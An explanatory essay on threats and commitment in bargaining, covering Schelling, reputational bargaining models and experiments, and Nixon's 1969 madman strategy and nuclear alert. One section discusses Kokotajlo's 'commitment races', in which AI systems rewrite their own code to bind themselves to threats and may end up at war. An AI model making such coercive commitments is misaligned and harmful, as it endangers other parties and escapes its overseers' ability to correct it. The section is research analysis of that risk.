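Schelling wrote in 1956 that a threat can't be too large if it works, because it is then never carried out, although a very large one may be hard to believe. This leaves out the chance that the threat fails. Suppose that B wants 10 more units and would also lose about 10,000 in the catastrophe. If B commits to causing the catastrophe whenever A refuses, B needs to be about 99.9 per cent sure that A will comply for the threat to be worth making. If a refusal leads to the catastrophe only one time in a thousand, B loses about 10 units on average when A refuses, so the threat is worth making at slightly better than even odds of compliance. This smaller threat is still just strong enough to move A.

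Ellsberg doubted that a blackmailer could use such calculations to decide what to do. Payoffs and risks are estimates in people's minds, so he concluded that successful blackmail is an art. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow is harsher in *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006). He sees Schelling's work on bargaining as typical of an American habit of relying on technical fixes and military strength instead of political insight and diplomacy.

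### Being bound, being irrational and seeming irrational

Kahn called this line of argument the "rationality of irrationality", a phrase that covers three different claims.

Being bound can be an advantage. The house buyer acts rationally throughout, since he has good reason to make the bet and, once he has made it, good reason to refuse a price of $17,000. A driver without a steering wheel has no choice left to make. An opponent who knows about the bet or the missing wheel can predict exactly what the buyer or the driver will do.

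The claim that being irrational can help someone is stranger, because an irrational person still has choices and makes bad ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), under the heading "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children one by one unless he opens his safe. The police are on their way but won't arrive in time. If the man gives up the gold, the robber may kill the whole family so that they can't identify his car. If he refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious. The man therefore takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. He asks the robber to kill his children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks him to go on. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber can only flee.

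Parfit concludes that it was rational for the man to make himself irrational, even though he might have hurt himself or his children while drugged. The man is the victim, so the drug protects him from a threat rather than strengthening one. Schelling had already written in 1956 that someone who seems unable to understand a threat, or too obstinate to heed it, may deter others from making it. A drug that made people carry out ruinous threats would likewise help a threatener.

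Philosophers disagree about whether the man acts rationally while drugged. Parfit holds that his acts are irrational, although taking the drug was not. David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Parfit's case makes Gauthier's view hard to accept, since asking a torturer to continue doesn't become sensible just because taking the drug was. The robber doesn't need to settle this, because he only has to predict what the man will do, but it matters more to a clear-headed threatener who hopes to do without the drug. If Parfit is right, such a person can't make the threat believable just by resolving to carry it out, because when the time comes they will see that they have no reason to. They need something that removes the choice or changes what they will want, such as a drug, a bet or an agent.

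Seeming irrational can also strengthen a threat, and Nixon tried this in Vietnam. Pretending is less risky than taking a drug that makes one irrational, because someone who is only pretending can back down if the victim refuses. But a victim who sees through the pretence knows this too, and the threat then fails. Schelling describes a man who knocks at a door and says that he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is, and Schelling thought that truly vengeful people would find it easiest to feign a desire for revenge. He also suggested that a threatener could pretend to believe, wrongly, that carrying out the threat would do him little harm. The victim then has to believe only that he has made a mistake, which is easier to believe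 of a person who otherwise seems sane.

### What the victim has to know, do and believe

Even a threatener who really is bound or mad can fail. Kahn pointed out that throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken wins only if the other driver is watching. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks it with nuclear weapons, but an American general orders an attack before the Soviets have announced that the machine exists. Schelling accepted this point from the start, writing that a commitment is a needless loss of flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it. A commitment also has to be precise, because a victim who sees a loophole will expect the threatener to use it. In 1950, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to European countries with sound policies and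 less to others. This wasn't convincing because the agency hadn't fixed the basic amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had kept its word. The need for precision makes it harder to seem mad, since a threat with exact terms and a clear deadline looks like the work of a careful person.

The victim must also still be able to comply. Throwing away the wheel is useless if the cars are too close for the other driver to turn. Schelling warned that a commitment may ask for more than the other side can concede, and that a threat has no force against a leader too weak to control the people he represents. *Arms and Influence* distinguishes deterrence, which aims to stop someone from acting, from compellence, which aims to make them act. A victim of deterrence can comply by doing nothing, but compellence requires a deadline and enough time to meet it. A demand for a larger share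 of a settlement is usually compellence. If the deadline passes, both sides would like to undo the commitment but disagree about how, because each way leads to a different settlement. Schelling advises helping an opponent who is ready to concede find an excuse, so that he doesn't look weak in later disputes.

Finally, the victim must believe that complying will end the danger. Ellsberg's formula takes C as certain. Suppose instead that A thinks there is a probability r that B will cause the catastrophe even if A complies. Complying is then worth (1 − r)C + rP, and A should comply only if

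p > [(D − C) + r(C − P)] / (D − P).

In the catastrophic case with a demand for 10 units, the critical risk rises from 0.1 per cent when r is zero to 1.1 per cent when r is 1 per cent. If B is equally dangerous whatever A does, A has no reason to give up anything. A reputation for unpredictability therefore helps Ellsberg's blackmailer only if complying reduces the danger. Parfit's robber has this problem even before the man takes the drug, because the robber may kill the family after getting the gold.

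Schelling replies that a threat of this kind needs a matching promise. He describes a game in which one player has to commit both to hurting the other if he refuses and to sparing him if he agrees, though the first player would otherwise do neither. Promises can be as hard to make believable as threats. A kidnapper may want to release his prisoner, and the prisoner may be glad to promise silence, but they may find no way to make the promise binding. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could commit a crime in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he talked. For compellence, *Arms and Influence* recommends starting something that stops being harmful only if the opponent responds. Rocking the boat meets this condition, because the rocking can end as soon as the other person starts to row. A threatener who seems mad has more trouble meeting it, because the victim has to expect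 him to be reckless until the victim complies and reliable afterwards.

A victim may also be able to strike first instead of resisting or complying. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, which grew out of another of the 1959 lectures, Ellsberg considers two nuclear powers that can each strike or wait. Suppose that for one of them, peace is worth 0, striking first is worth −60 and being struck first is worth −100 (the numbers are illustrative). It should strike first if it thinks the chance that the other will strike is above 60 per cent. If a first strike would destroy most of the other side's weapons, so that striking first is worth −10, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. A leader who seems mad may convince a rival that refusing a demand is dangerous, but may also convince it that waiting is dangerous and that it should strike first.

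## What happens when both sides pose as unyielding?

Schelling's house buyer wins because the seller has made no bet of his own. Suppose the seller would be happy with $16,000 but has bet a friend $5,000 that he won't accept less than $19,000. The buyer still loses his own bet with a friend if he pays more than $16,000. No price now suits both of them, so the house stays unsold even though the buyer thinks it is worth $20,000.

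Parties that only pretend to be committed can still give in, but each would rather the other did, and each suspects that the other is pretending too. Economists have worked out how long such a standoff should last, who should give in and how much the parties lose by it.

### Why ordinary parties imitate obstinate ones

The theory assumes a small chance that a party really is unyielding. Such an obstinate type always demands the same share, accepts any offer that gives it at least that much and rejects everything else. The idea that a few unusual types can change how everybody else behaves dates from 1982, when David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson applied it to repeated games. In one application, a chain store faces a new competitor in one town after another. In any single town, a price war costs the store more than sharing the market would. But if the competitors think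 there is a small chance that the owner enjoys price wars, even an owner who hates them has a reason to start them in the first few towns, because each one makes the remaining competitors more cautious.

Roger Myerson applied the idea to bargaining in 1991, and *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) builds on his model. Suppose B may be an obstinate type that insists on 70 units out of 100, while everyone knows that A is not obstinate. If B keeps refusing anything less, A grows more convinced that B is obstinate and eventually gives in. Near that point, even an ordinary B would hold out a little longer, so A gains nothing by waiting through the last few refusals and gives in earlier. The same reasoning then applies to the earlier date. When offers follow one another quickly, A gives B 70 almost at once, however small the initial chance that B is obstinate and whichever side is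 more patient.

*The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022) explains why ordinary parties can't all be honest in such a situation. If they were, only obstinate types would demand 70, so anyone who heard that demand would believe it and settle for 30. Any ordinary party could then get 70 by demanding it.

### The war of attrition

Abreu and Gul allow both sides to be obstinate with some small probability. Each party names a demand. An ordinary party can then keep insisting on it or make another offer, but making another offer shows that it isn't obstinate, which puts it in the position of Myerson's A. It will end up with whatever the other side's demand leaves over, so it might as well concede. Abreu and Gul prove that if both sides can make offers often enough, bargaining reduces to this choice between insisting and conceding, whatever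 the rules about who makes offers when. Economists call such a contest a war of attrition, because delay hurts both sides while each waits for the other to quit.

In this illustration, A and B each demand 60 of the 100 units, so whoever concedes gets 40. Both discount the future at 5 per cent a month, and each thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the other is obstinate. For now, assume that B is risk-neutral like A and that neither can fall back on a contest, so both get nothing if neither ever concedes.

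Consider B's choice between conceding today and waiting another month. Waiting costs B 5 per cent of 40, or 2 units. If A concedes during the month, B gets 60 instead of 40, a gain of 20. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if A's chance of conceding that month is above 10 per cent, and not if it is below. If A were sure to concede faster than that, B would never give in, and if A conceded more slowly, B would give in immediately. The standoff can continue only if the chance is 10 per cent. In general, party *i* concedes at the rate

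λ_i = r_j (1 − a_i) / (a_i + a_j − 1),

where a_i and a_j are the two demands as fractions of the stake and r_j is the other party's discount rate. The numerator is what a month's delay costs the other party, and the denominator is what the other party gains if *i* gives in.

Meanwhile each party's reputation for obstinacy grows. Only ordinary parties ever concede, so the longer B holds out, the more likely it is that B is obstinate. With these numbers, the probability rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent after 23 months and reaches certainty after 46, because an ordinary B would have conceded by then.

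Both parties' obstinacy must become certain at the same moment. If B's became certain first, an ordinary A would have nothing to wait for and would concede that day. But an ordinary B would foresee this and refuse to give in during the days before, so those refusals would no longer be evidence that B was obstinate.

Each side has a 10 per cent chance of conceding in any month, so the wait lasts about five months on average, which at these discount rates reduces the value of the stake by a fifth. Each ordinary party expects 40 units, the same as it would have got by conceding on the first day. The two could have settled for 50 each at any time. Abreu and Gul show that when the parties are evenly matched and each demands a share *a*, the fraction of the stake lost is always more than 2a − 1, so two demands for 70 would waste over 40 units. Almost all of the loss comes from delay, because the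 parties fail to agree only when both are obstinate, which happens one time in 10,000 here.

### Who gives in first

Most pairs are not evenly matched. Let z_i be the initial probability that party *i* is obstinate. If *i* concedes at its steady rate from the start, its reputation reaches certainty at time

T_i = −ln(z_i) / λ_i.

The party whose reputation would take longer to reach certainty is the weaker one, and it has to make up the difference on the first day. It concedes then with a probability high enough that, if it doesn't concede, the other side becomes more convinced that it is unyielding and the two reputations reach certainty together. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time. The last row extends the model to a B whose utility is the square root of its share and who discounts that utility at 5 per cent a month.

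| What changes | T for A, in months | T for B, in months | Chance that B concedes at once | A expects (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 | 46 | 0% | 40 |
| B discounts at 10% a month | 23 | 46 | 90% | 58 |
| A's chance of being obstinate is 10% | 23 | 46 | 90% | 58 |
| A demands 55 instead of 60 | 31 | 35 | 40% | 46 |
| B is risk-averse | 21 | 46 | 92% | 58 |

Being more patient than B helps A indirectly. An impatient B needs a better reason to keep waiting, so A must be more likely to concede each month. If A still hasn't conceded, it looks obstinate sooner. A stronger initial reputation has the same effect more directly. In this model, a party also strengthens its position by asking for less. B loses less by giving in to a demand for 55, and in the fourth row A ends up with more by demanding less.

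Risk aversion works almost exactly like impatience. If B has square-root utility, it cares less about the difference between 40 and 60 than a risk-neutral party would, so it is less willing to wait for the larger amount. The less risk-averse party has the advantage here as well, even though the parties never toss a coin.

As real obstinacy becomes rarer, ordinary parties gain less and less from the pose if there is doubt on both sides, but not in Myerson's case of one-sided doubt. If B discounts at 10 per cent a month and each side has a one in 10,000 chance of being obstinate, B concedes at once 99 per cent of the time. Abreu and Gul, building on work by Shinsuke Kambe, show that as both chances shrink in proportion, delay disappears, except when the two sides are perfectly balanced. If obstinate types with every size of demand are possible, the shares also become predictable. Each party's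 share is inversely proportional to its discount rate, as in Rubinstein's model, where nobody is obstinate.

As true obstinacy becomes rarer, posing as unyielding eventually wins nothing beyond what patience would have won anyway, because the parties undercut each other. Between two equally patient parties, the one that demands 55 is stronger than the one that demands 60, and the one that demands 51 is stronger still. But convergence to this outcome can be very slow when the two sides are nearly equal. If A demands 55 and B demands 60, B concedes at once 40 per cent of the time when the chance of obstinacy is one in a hundred, and still only 78 per cent of the time when it is one in a million. Two well-matched rivals could therefore waste a good deal even if hardly anyone is truly obstinate.

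A party can also pretend to be patient. In *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining*, one party's discount rate is known and the other's could be either of two values. If there is a small chance that a party is obstinate and will never change its demand, the two nearly always agree almost immediately, and the party that doesn't know its opponent's rate gets about what it would get against the more patient type. Suppose that A discounts at 5 per cent and B at 10, but A thinks B's rate might also be 5. B then gets about half the stake, instead of the third it would get if A knew its rate. If B can delay its first demand, however, agreement may take a long time, and the terms depend on how likely B was to be patient at the outset.

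### A fallback limits the pose

Abreu and Gul assume that parties who never agree get nothing. In most real disputes, either side can leave and take some alternative, which protects it against large demands. If a demand is so large that a party would get more by leaving than by conceding, that party will never concede, so nobody gains by imitating a type that makes the demand. Two ordinary parties then have no reason to delay a settlement. Heggedal and colleagues attribute this result to Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel, who published it in 2002.

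In the running example, the fallback is a contest worth 40 to A and only 20 to the risk-averse B. If B poses as an obstinate type that demands 65, A will choose the contest over the remaining 35, so B gains nothing by posing as a type that demands more than 60. A can successfully pose as a type that demands up to 80, because B would rather take anything over 20 than fight. If B passes for risk-neutral, however, A will believe that B would fight rather than take less than 40, and will have no reason to demand more than 60. Feigned risk neutrality therefore protects B against a stubborn A as well as raising B's own claim.

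*'Take it or Leave it' Offers* models a negotiator who can imitate an obstinate type that will walk out unless the other side accepts its demand by a deadline. When only one side can set such a deadline, the parties reach an efficient deal, but that side gains bargaining power.

### Do people behave this way?

All these results need a few parties that really are obstinate, or at least a widespread belief that they exist. As some evidence for such parties, Heggedal and colleagues cite ultimatum experiments, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Demands for more than 80 per cent are refused so often that they lower the proposer's earnings, yet some people keep making them in later rounds, after they have had time to learn. Heggedal and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi that evolution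 doesn't eliminate obstinate types if careful reasoning lowers a party's payoff even slightly and some pairs of obstinate types can agree with each other.

Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested the Abreu–Gul model in the laboratory. Paired participants simultaneously claimed shares of a sum of money. If their claims together exceeded the sum, they entered a war of attrition in which each repeatedly chose to insist or give in. When the experimenters introduced obstinate types into some of the games, ordinary participants imitated them, as the theory predicts. Embrey and colleagues describe the agreement with the theory as qualitative. Because participants could only insist or give in, the experiment did not test whether ordinary bargaining turns into a war of attrition.

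Heggedal and colleagues gave their participants more freedom. Pairs took turns making offers and could change their demands, but the money shrank by 10 per cent each round. In theory, the first proposer should ask for about 53 per cent when there are no obstinate types. In some treatments, participants knew that they might be playing against a robot that always demanded 70 per cent. In some treatments, they could also walk away with a third of the money, slightly more than the 30 per cent that the robot left them. The theory predicts that participants will copy the robot when they can't walk away and stop copying it when they can.

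Participants copied the robots when they couldn't walk away, and the option to leave sharply reduced imitation and delay. Without robots, the option reduced delay but had no effect on imitation. Heggedal and colleagues conclude that the option to leave discourages the pose only if people share a belief about what an obstinate party looks like. The experimenters had created that belief by announcing the robots' demand, but rivals in a new kind of negotiation would have no such announcement.

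The option to leave didn't save any money overall, because participants used it too often. Some preferred to walk away with a third rather than accept an unequal offer worth more, which Heggedal and colleagues attribute mostly to a dislike of unfairness. Many also kept making aggressive demands in later games. A party that poses as obstinate may therefore face opponents who leave out of resentment even when conceding would earn them more. Abreu and Gul's theory doesn't include such opponents.

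### Racing to commit

In a war of attrition, an ordinary party can always give in. But if parties can really bind themselves not to, each has a reason to do so first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this could lead to disaster among AI systems that can rewrite themselves. His argument is about what he calls consequentialists, agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and so don't care whether a situation arose from someone else's bad behaviour. A consequentialist threatens anyone who is likely to give in without retaliating. It also gives in to any credible threat, unless it expects that doing so will invite many more.

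Among such agents, whoever commits first does very well. The order depends on what each agent knows when it commits. An agent that learns of another's commitment before making its own will adapt to it, so each wants to commit before learning what the others have done. Kokotajlo expects agents to weigh this against the benefits of thinking longer, but he thinks the pressure will make them commit much sooner than they should.

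In an illustrative game, A and B divide 100 units. Each can either commit blindly to demanding 70, or look at what the other has done and respond. If one commits and the other looks, they get 70 and 30. If both look, they get 50 each, and if both commit, they get nothing. Each is tempted to commit as long as the other's chance of committing is below 40 per cent. In the equilibrium where both are equally likely to commit, each does so 40 per cent of the time. Both therefore commit 16 per cent of the time, and each gets 42 units on average, instead of the 50 they would get if both always looked.

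If each side also lost 10,000 units of its own in a collision, then by the same calculation each would commit only about once in 500 games, so careful agents would rarely collide when a collision is ruinous. Kokotajlo worries that AI systems will make their commitments early, while they are still thinking poorly. He gives the example of two AIs that each think briefly about game theory and then commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

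When breakdown gives both parties nothing, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions for a risk-neutral party and one with square-root utility differ by only about 5 units out of 100. If the risk-neutral party has committed to its Nash share and its opponent has committed to refusing anything below its Kalai–Smorodinsky share, they could lose all 100 units over that difference.

One objection is that people rarely carry out threats that would also hurt themselves, so AIs won't either. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself by changing its own code, that other AIs would find such a commitment easier to believe, and that some AIs would be hard to retaliate against. He labelled his post "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held", but a year later he added a note saying he thought the problem was among the most important to work on.

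### Must a sensible party give in?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied in the comments that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to someone who seems committed. If somebody demanded $6 out of $10 from him when he thought $5 was fair, he would agree slightly less than five times in six. The other side would then average a little less than $5 and gain nothing from the demand, however early it had committed. He suspected that two highly intelligent agents would find some way to avoid a race, just as he thinks they could avoid betraying each other in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

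Kokotajlo mostly agreed. But his argument is about consequentialists, and Yudkowsky's agent, which sometimes turns down $4 to discourage an unfair demand, is not one in his sense, because refusing costs it money at the moment it refuses. He fears that real AIs will be less wise than that agent. Textbook accounts of rational choice are consequentialist, and an AI might adopt one early on and already be caught in a race by the time it could choose something better.

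Another commenter, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, doubted that anyone knew the solution even in theory. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one game, but nobody had turned that into a general rule for making decisions. Yudkowsky accepted this and said he had only described what a solution would need to look like.

Another objection is that refusing to give in works only if the other side adapts to the refusal. An opponent might have committed for the same reason, to avoid losing bargaining power by seeming willing to compromise. Kokotajlo answered that an agent that never gives in to threats can't be exploited by them, but conceded that it could still suffer if its opponents carried them out. He remained fairly hopeful, pointing out that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is uncommon because governments suppress it. An agent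 that often makes extreme commitments would also get into many fights with agents that don't yield, and might provoke the others into joining forces against it.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) offers a more confident answer, at least for artificial superintelligence (ASI). It considers AIs that bargain by simulating each other and may never meet. The paper argues that such an AI has no need to hurry, because it can think for as long as it likes before simulating the other side and needs to commit only just before it does so. It also argues that because both sides know this, each will choose a commitment that is likely to be compatible with the other's.

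If the commitments overlap slightly, the damage can be small. In the post's example, each side claims 51 of 100 units. Each commits to destroying whatever the other holds above 49, plus half a unit for every unit by which its own holding falls short of 51. Both end up with 47. The additional punishment deters a party from claiming 70 on the off chance that the other has claimed only 30. But the scheme depends on each side guessing the other's claim well. Under the same rule, two claims of 60 would leave each side with 20, worse than the 40 that each expects from the war of attrition with the same demands.

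Within days of publication, the author found a possibly fatal flaw. A party might benefit from adding an exception to its commitment, so that it yields to anyone who took a hard line before they could have known about the exception. Yielding to them is better than fighting, and it seems not to encourage others, since the exception excludes anyone who commits because of it. But then a party that takes a hard line without thinking about any of this wins again, and the race to commit may restart. One reply was that if agents routinely yielded to opponents that seemed mindless, schemers would pose as mindless, and the agents would learn to refuse them all. Whether that is enough depends on how well real agents can predict each other, and nobody has shown that any actual system can do this well enough.

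### What the parties have to know

Pretending to be obstinate works only if the other side can't tell that it is a pretense. If A and B could inspect each other's code and see that neither is obstinate, neither could gain from pretending, and their patience would decide the split. If only B allows inspection, it does badly. Abreu and Gul show that as the chance that B is obstinate falls to zero while A's stays fixed, A's payoff approaches the greediest demand that any obstinate A might make. If a few obstinate types would demand 90, an ordinary A gets nearly 90. So neither side would want to reveal itself unless the other did so at the same time.

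Not knowing each other's minimums prevents efficient trade only in some cases. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) shows that a buyer and a seller with private valuations can always trade efficiently if both know that some price suits them. If they aren't sure that such a price exists, no voluntary, unsubsidised procedure will make them trade in every case where both would gain, as Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. When both valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, even the best procedure captures only 84 per cent of the possible gains.

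The theorem assumes risk-neutral traders, so it applies only loosely to contenders whose attitudes to risk vary. If A doesn't know whether B's minimum is 20 or 40, both still know that they would each prefer an even split to the contest, so hidden attitudes to risk alone need not cause a breakdown. But if each might be the risk-seeking C, who needs about 57, some pairs have no deal that both would accept, and the others have a harder time proving that they can agree.

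A commitment brings an advantage only if the other side learns of it before making its own. If each party can see the other's commitment before committing itself, the two will not commit to incompatible demands. But the party that commits first gets more, so the other may prefer not to look. If neither looks, their commitments can clash, and learning about each other's afterwards doesn't help. Naming a demand that one can still abandon is different. Abreu and Gul find that as obstinate parties become rare, it stops mattering who names a demand first, so trying to speak first is worthwhile only for parties that can really bind themselves.

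## What did Nixon's madman strategy consist of, and what did it achieve?

In 1969, Richard Nixon tried to frighten North Vietnam and the Soviet Union into concessions without committing himself to anything. When he became president that January, more than half a million American troops were in South Vietnam, fighting communist forces backed by the North, which the Soviet Union armed. Peace talks in Paris were getting nowhere. Nixon wanted both the American and North Vietnamese armies to leave the South, on terms that gave the South Vietnamese government a chance to survive.

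### Was there really a strategy?

The phrase "Madman Theory" comes from *The Ends of Power*, the 1978 memoir of H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff. Haldeman recalled that during the 1968 election campaign, Nixon said he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to stop the war. Aides would let slip that Nixon was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. Nixon expected Ho Chi Minh, the North's leader, to then hurry to Paris to beg for peace.

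Haldeman's account is weak evidence for Nixon's exact words. Haldeman published it with a co-author about ten years after the conversation, while in prison for his part in the Watergate cover-up. The historian Jeremi Suri reports in *Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam* that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, denied that a madman theory was ever in operation.

Documents from the time support the substance of Haldeman's account. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Kimball published many of them with their book *Nixon's Nuclear Specter*. Burr and Kimball (2015) include a paper that Kissinger sent Nixon in March 1969, arguing for making the Soviets worry that the United States "may get out of control", and a record of an August 1972 conversation in which Kissinger told a Defense Department official that the president's strategy was to "push so many chips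 into the pot" that the other side would think "we might be 'crazy'". Kissinger was describing Nixon's strategy rather than his own, but the remark is hard to reconcile with his later denial. Burr and Kimball note that few statements this explicit have come to light.

Nixon also thought he had seen such a threat work. He had been vice president under Dwight Eisenhower, who believed that a nuclear warning to China, passed through India's prime minister, had helped end the Korean War in 1953. State Department officials looked into the story in 1965 and found messages that the Chinese could have taken as a nuclear threat, but nothing as specific as Eisenhower remembered. Burr and Kimball think other considerations mattered far more to Mao Zedong.

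### Warnings with a deadline

A week after taking office, Nixon and his advisers discussed military actions that might "jar" the North Vietnamese in Paris. Pentagon planners listed operations that the United States could carry out or fake. The most startling was a "technical escalation", which would hint at the use of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, partly by sending experts in them to the Far East. The defense secretary, Melvin Laird, forwarded the list to Kissinger but wrote that its disadvantages impressed him more than its chances of success. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) reports that Kissinger asked for something less conspicuous and less risky. In March, the United States began secretly bombing communist bases in Cambodia. *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* (Los Angeles Times) reports that a plan by Kissinger's assistant, Alexander Haig,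 had listed bombing there as one of several possible "signals".

The next signal was a pure bluff. In April, Nixon ordered the Navy to practise laying mines, to make the North Vietnamese think it was about to close Haiphong, their main port. The Navy shipped 1,000 mines to the Philippines, and carrier pilots rehearsed dropping them. Two Senate investigators discovered the exercise by chance that summer, refused to believe the officers who called it routine, and worried that the war was about to escalate. The North Vietnamese did not change their position.

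In July, Nixon asked Jean Sainteny, a French intermediary, to tell Hanoi that without a "valid solution" by 1 November he would turn to "measures of great consequence and force". He did not specify what would count as a solution or what the measures would be. On 3 August, he told the president of Romania, who had his own contacts in Hanoi, that he did not make idle threats. On 27 September, Nixon telephoned Kissinger during Kissinger's meeting with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, as Nixon and Kissinger had arranged. Kissinger then passed on Nixon's message to Dobrynin that the train "had just left the station and was heading down the tracks."

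Kissinger had also given Dobrynin a reason to doubt these threats. In May, he told Dobrynin that Nixon would accept any political system in South Vietnam, provided that a "fairly reasonable interval" passed between the agreement and the change of system. Kissinger and his colleagues often spoke privately of such an interval, meaning enough time that the fall of South Vietnam would not look like an American failure. Moscow therefore had grounds to think that the United States would settle for much less than it was demanding.

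### Duck Hook

After the mining bluff failed, Kissinger had the Navy plan a real mining operation, code-named Duck Hook. In September, he asked a small group of aides to plan a "savage, decisive blow" and told them he refused to believe North Vietnam had no breaking point. Their plan combined mines with short, intense bombing of targets that President Johnson had spared, including the dikes of the Red River delta. In *Nixon White House Considered Nuclear Options Against North Vietnam, Declassified Documents Reveal*, Burr and Kimball (2006) quote the group's stated aim of doing "unacceptable damage" to North Vietnamese society without destroying the country, since destroying it might bring in China or the Soviet Union.

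The planners also considered nuclear weapons, and a paper of 13 September included options to use them against three passes between North Vietnam and Laos and two railways to China. Two of Kissinger's aides, Anthony Lake and Roger Morris, wrote later that month that the president had to decide before the operation began how far he would go, because he could not face the question of tactical nuclear weapons in the middle of it. Burr and Kimball conclude that it is unclear from the papers whether Nixon or Kissinger had asked for nuclear plans. Laird later told them that he had thought the idea "laughable" but that Kissinger ruled nothing out.

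Nixon cancelled Duck Hook between 2 and 6 October. Both Laird and Secretary of State William Rogers opposed escalation. Nixon doubted that public support would last the three to six months the operation might need, and opponents of the war had planned huge demonstrations for mid-October and mid-November, on either side of his deadline. He considered attacking before the first demonstration, but Kissinger warned that striking before 1 November would "look as if we tricked them". The National Security Archive's *The Movement and the 'Madman'* (2023) describes a documentary of the same name in which the strength of the antiwar movement forces Nixon to abandon his plans. Burr and Kimball give the protests as one reason among several. Nixon had also concluded that his threats since July had not moved Hanoi, and a lull in the fighting suggested that South Vietnam's army might be able to take over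 the war.

### The nuclear alert of October 1969

Nixon's ultimatum was about to expire with no attack to follow it. He worried that the communists would "mistake as weakness" his failure to act, so he ordered a secret worldwide alert of American forces, including nuclear forces, which ran from 13 to 30 October. The Pentagon called it the Joint Chiefs of Staff Readiness Test. Kissinger wanted the Soviets to conclude that the United States was getting ready for "any eventuality on or about 1 November".

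The Air Force stopped bomber training flights so that more bombers would be ready for war. The Navy sent as many missile submarines to sea as it could, and its ships shadowed Soviet freighters bound for Haiphong. From 27 to 30 October, in Operation Giant Lance, B-52 bombers flew patrols with nuclear weapons on board.

Popular accounts make the alert sound more menacing than it was. Common Dreams' *Nixon's Madman Strategy* (2005) calls it a "full global war readiness alert", but the Pentagon deliberately left the official alert level unchanged. Suri describes 18 bombers racing towards the Soviet border, but the Air Force order that Burr and Kimball found had them circling over eastern Alaska. Commanders were to take steps that the Soviets would notice but not find threatening, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff instructed spokesmen by cable to say, if asked, that the military was testing its readiness.

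Historians disagree about the alert's purpose. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011), State Department historians with full access to the classified record found no definitive explanation. One possibility is that Nixon wanted Moscow to think he might attack North Vietnam with nuclear weapons. The other is that he wanted to deter the Soviet Union from bombing China's nuclear facilities during their border dispute, which intelligence reports indicated Soviet leaders were considering.

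The evidence that Vietnam motivated the alert is stronger. On 17 October, during the alert, Haldeman wrote in his diary that Kissinger had "all sorts of signal-type activity" under way to "jar" the Soviets and the North Vietnamese. The diary is better evidence than his memoir because he wrote the entry that same day. The instructions also mentioned the 1 November deadline, and Kissinger told Suri that the alert was meant to back up American threats and get Soviet help in Vietnam. China could still have been a second motive.

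### What Soviet leaders noticed

Soviet forces noticed some of the activity. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Laird that the Soviet navy had spotted American ships in the Gulf of Aden, and American intelligence saw Soviet ships reverse course in the Red Sea on 21 October. On 27 October, the CIA reported no sign of "acute concern" in Moscow and no mention of the alert in Soviet diplomacy or news media. That report is dated the day Giant Lance began, so it is weak evidence of how the Soviets reacted to the bomber flights. Censors have removed most of the American intelligence on Soviet reactions from the released documents.

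Burr and Kimball found no sign of the alert in the memoirs of Dobrynin or of Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister. While the alert was under way, Kissinger took Dobrynin's request to see Nixon as a possible "big break" on Vietnam, but no break followed. Burr and Kimball conclude that the alert had no effect on Soviet policy towards Vietnam or on Hanoi's position in Paris, and 1 November passed without an agreement or an attack. China put its forces on alert, which Nixon had not intended, in response either to the Americans or to something the Soviets had done.

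### The risk of an accident

Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, judged that the alert "produced the worst of all worlds" because it was both ineffective and dangerous. One danger was a mid-air collision. The bombers stayed up for 18 hours and refuelled in flight near the polar ice, where a gust of wind or a pilot's mistake could have sent a tanker full of fuel into a plane carrying nuclear weapons. A similar collision had happened in 1966 over Palomares in Spain, where conventional explosives in two hydrogen bombs went off on impact and spread plutonium over the countryside. The Air Force ended its routine flights with nuclear weapons on board after another armed B-52 crashed in Greenland in 1968, but Giant Lance put such weapons back in the air less than two years later.

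The Soviets might also have misread what they saw. The Pentagon had long planned a nuclear war exercise, High Heels, for the same month. An intelligence officer warned of a "hazardous situation" if the Soviets intercepted a practice message ordering the use of nuclear weapons while real American forces were preparing for war. Laird wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused, so Laird confined the exercise to officials in Washington. The Pentagon also ruled out extra reconnaissance flights near Soviet territory because they could have caused an incident.

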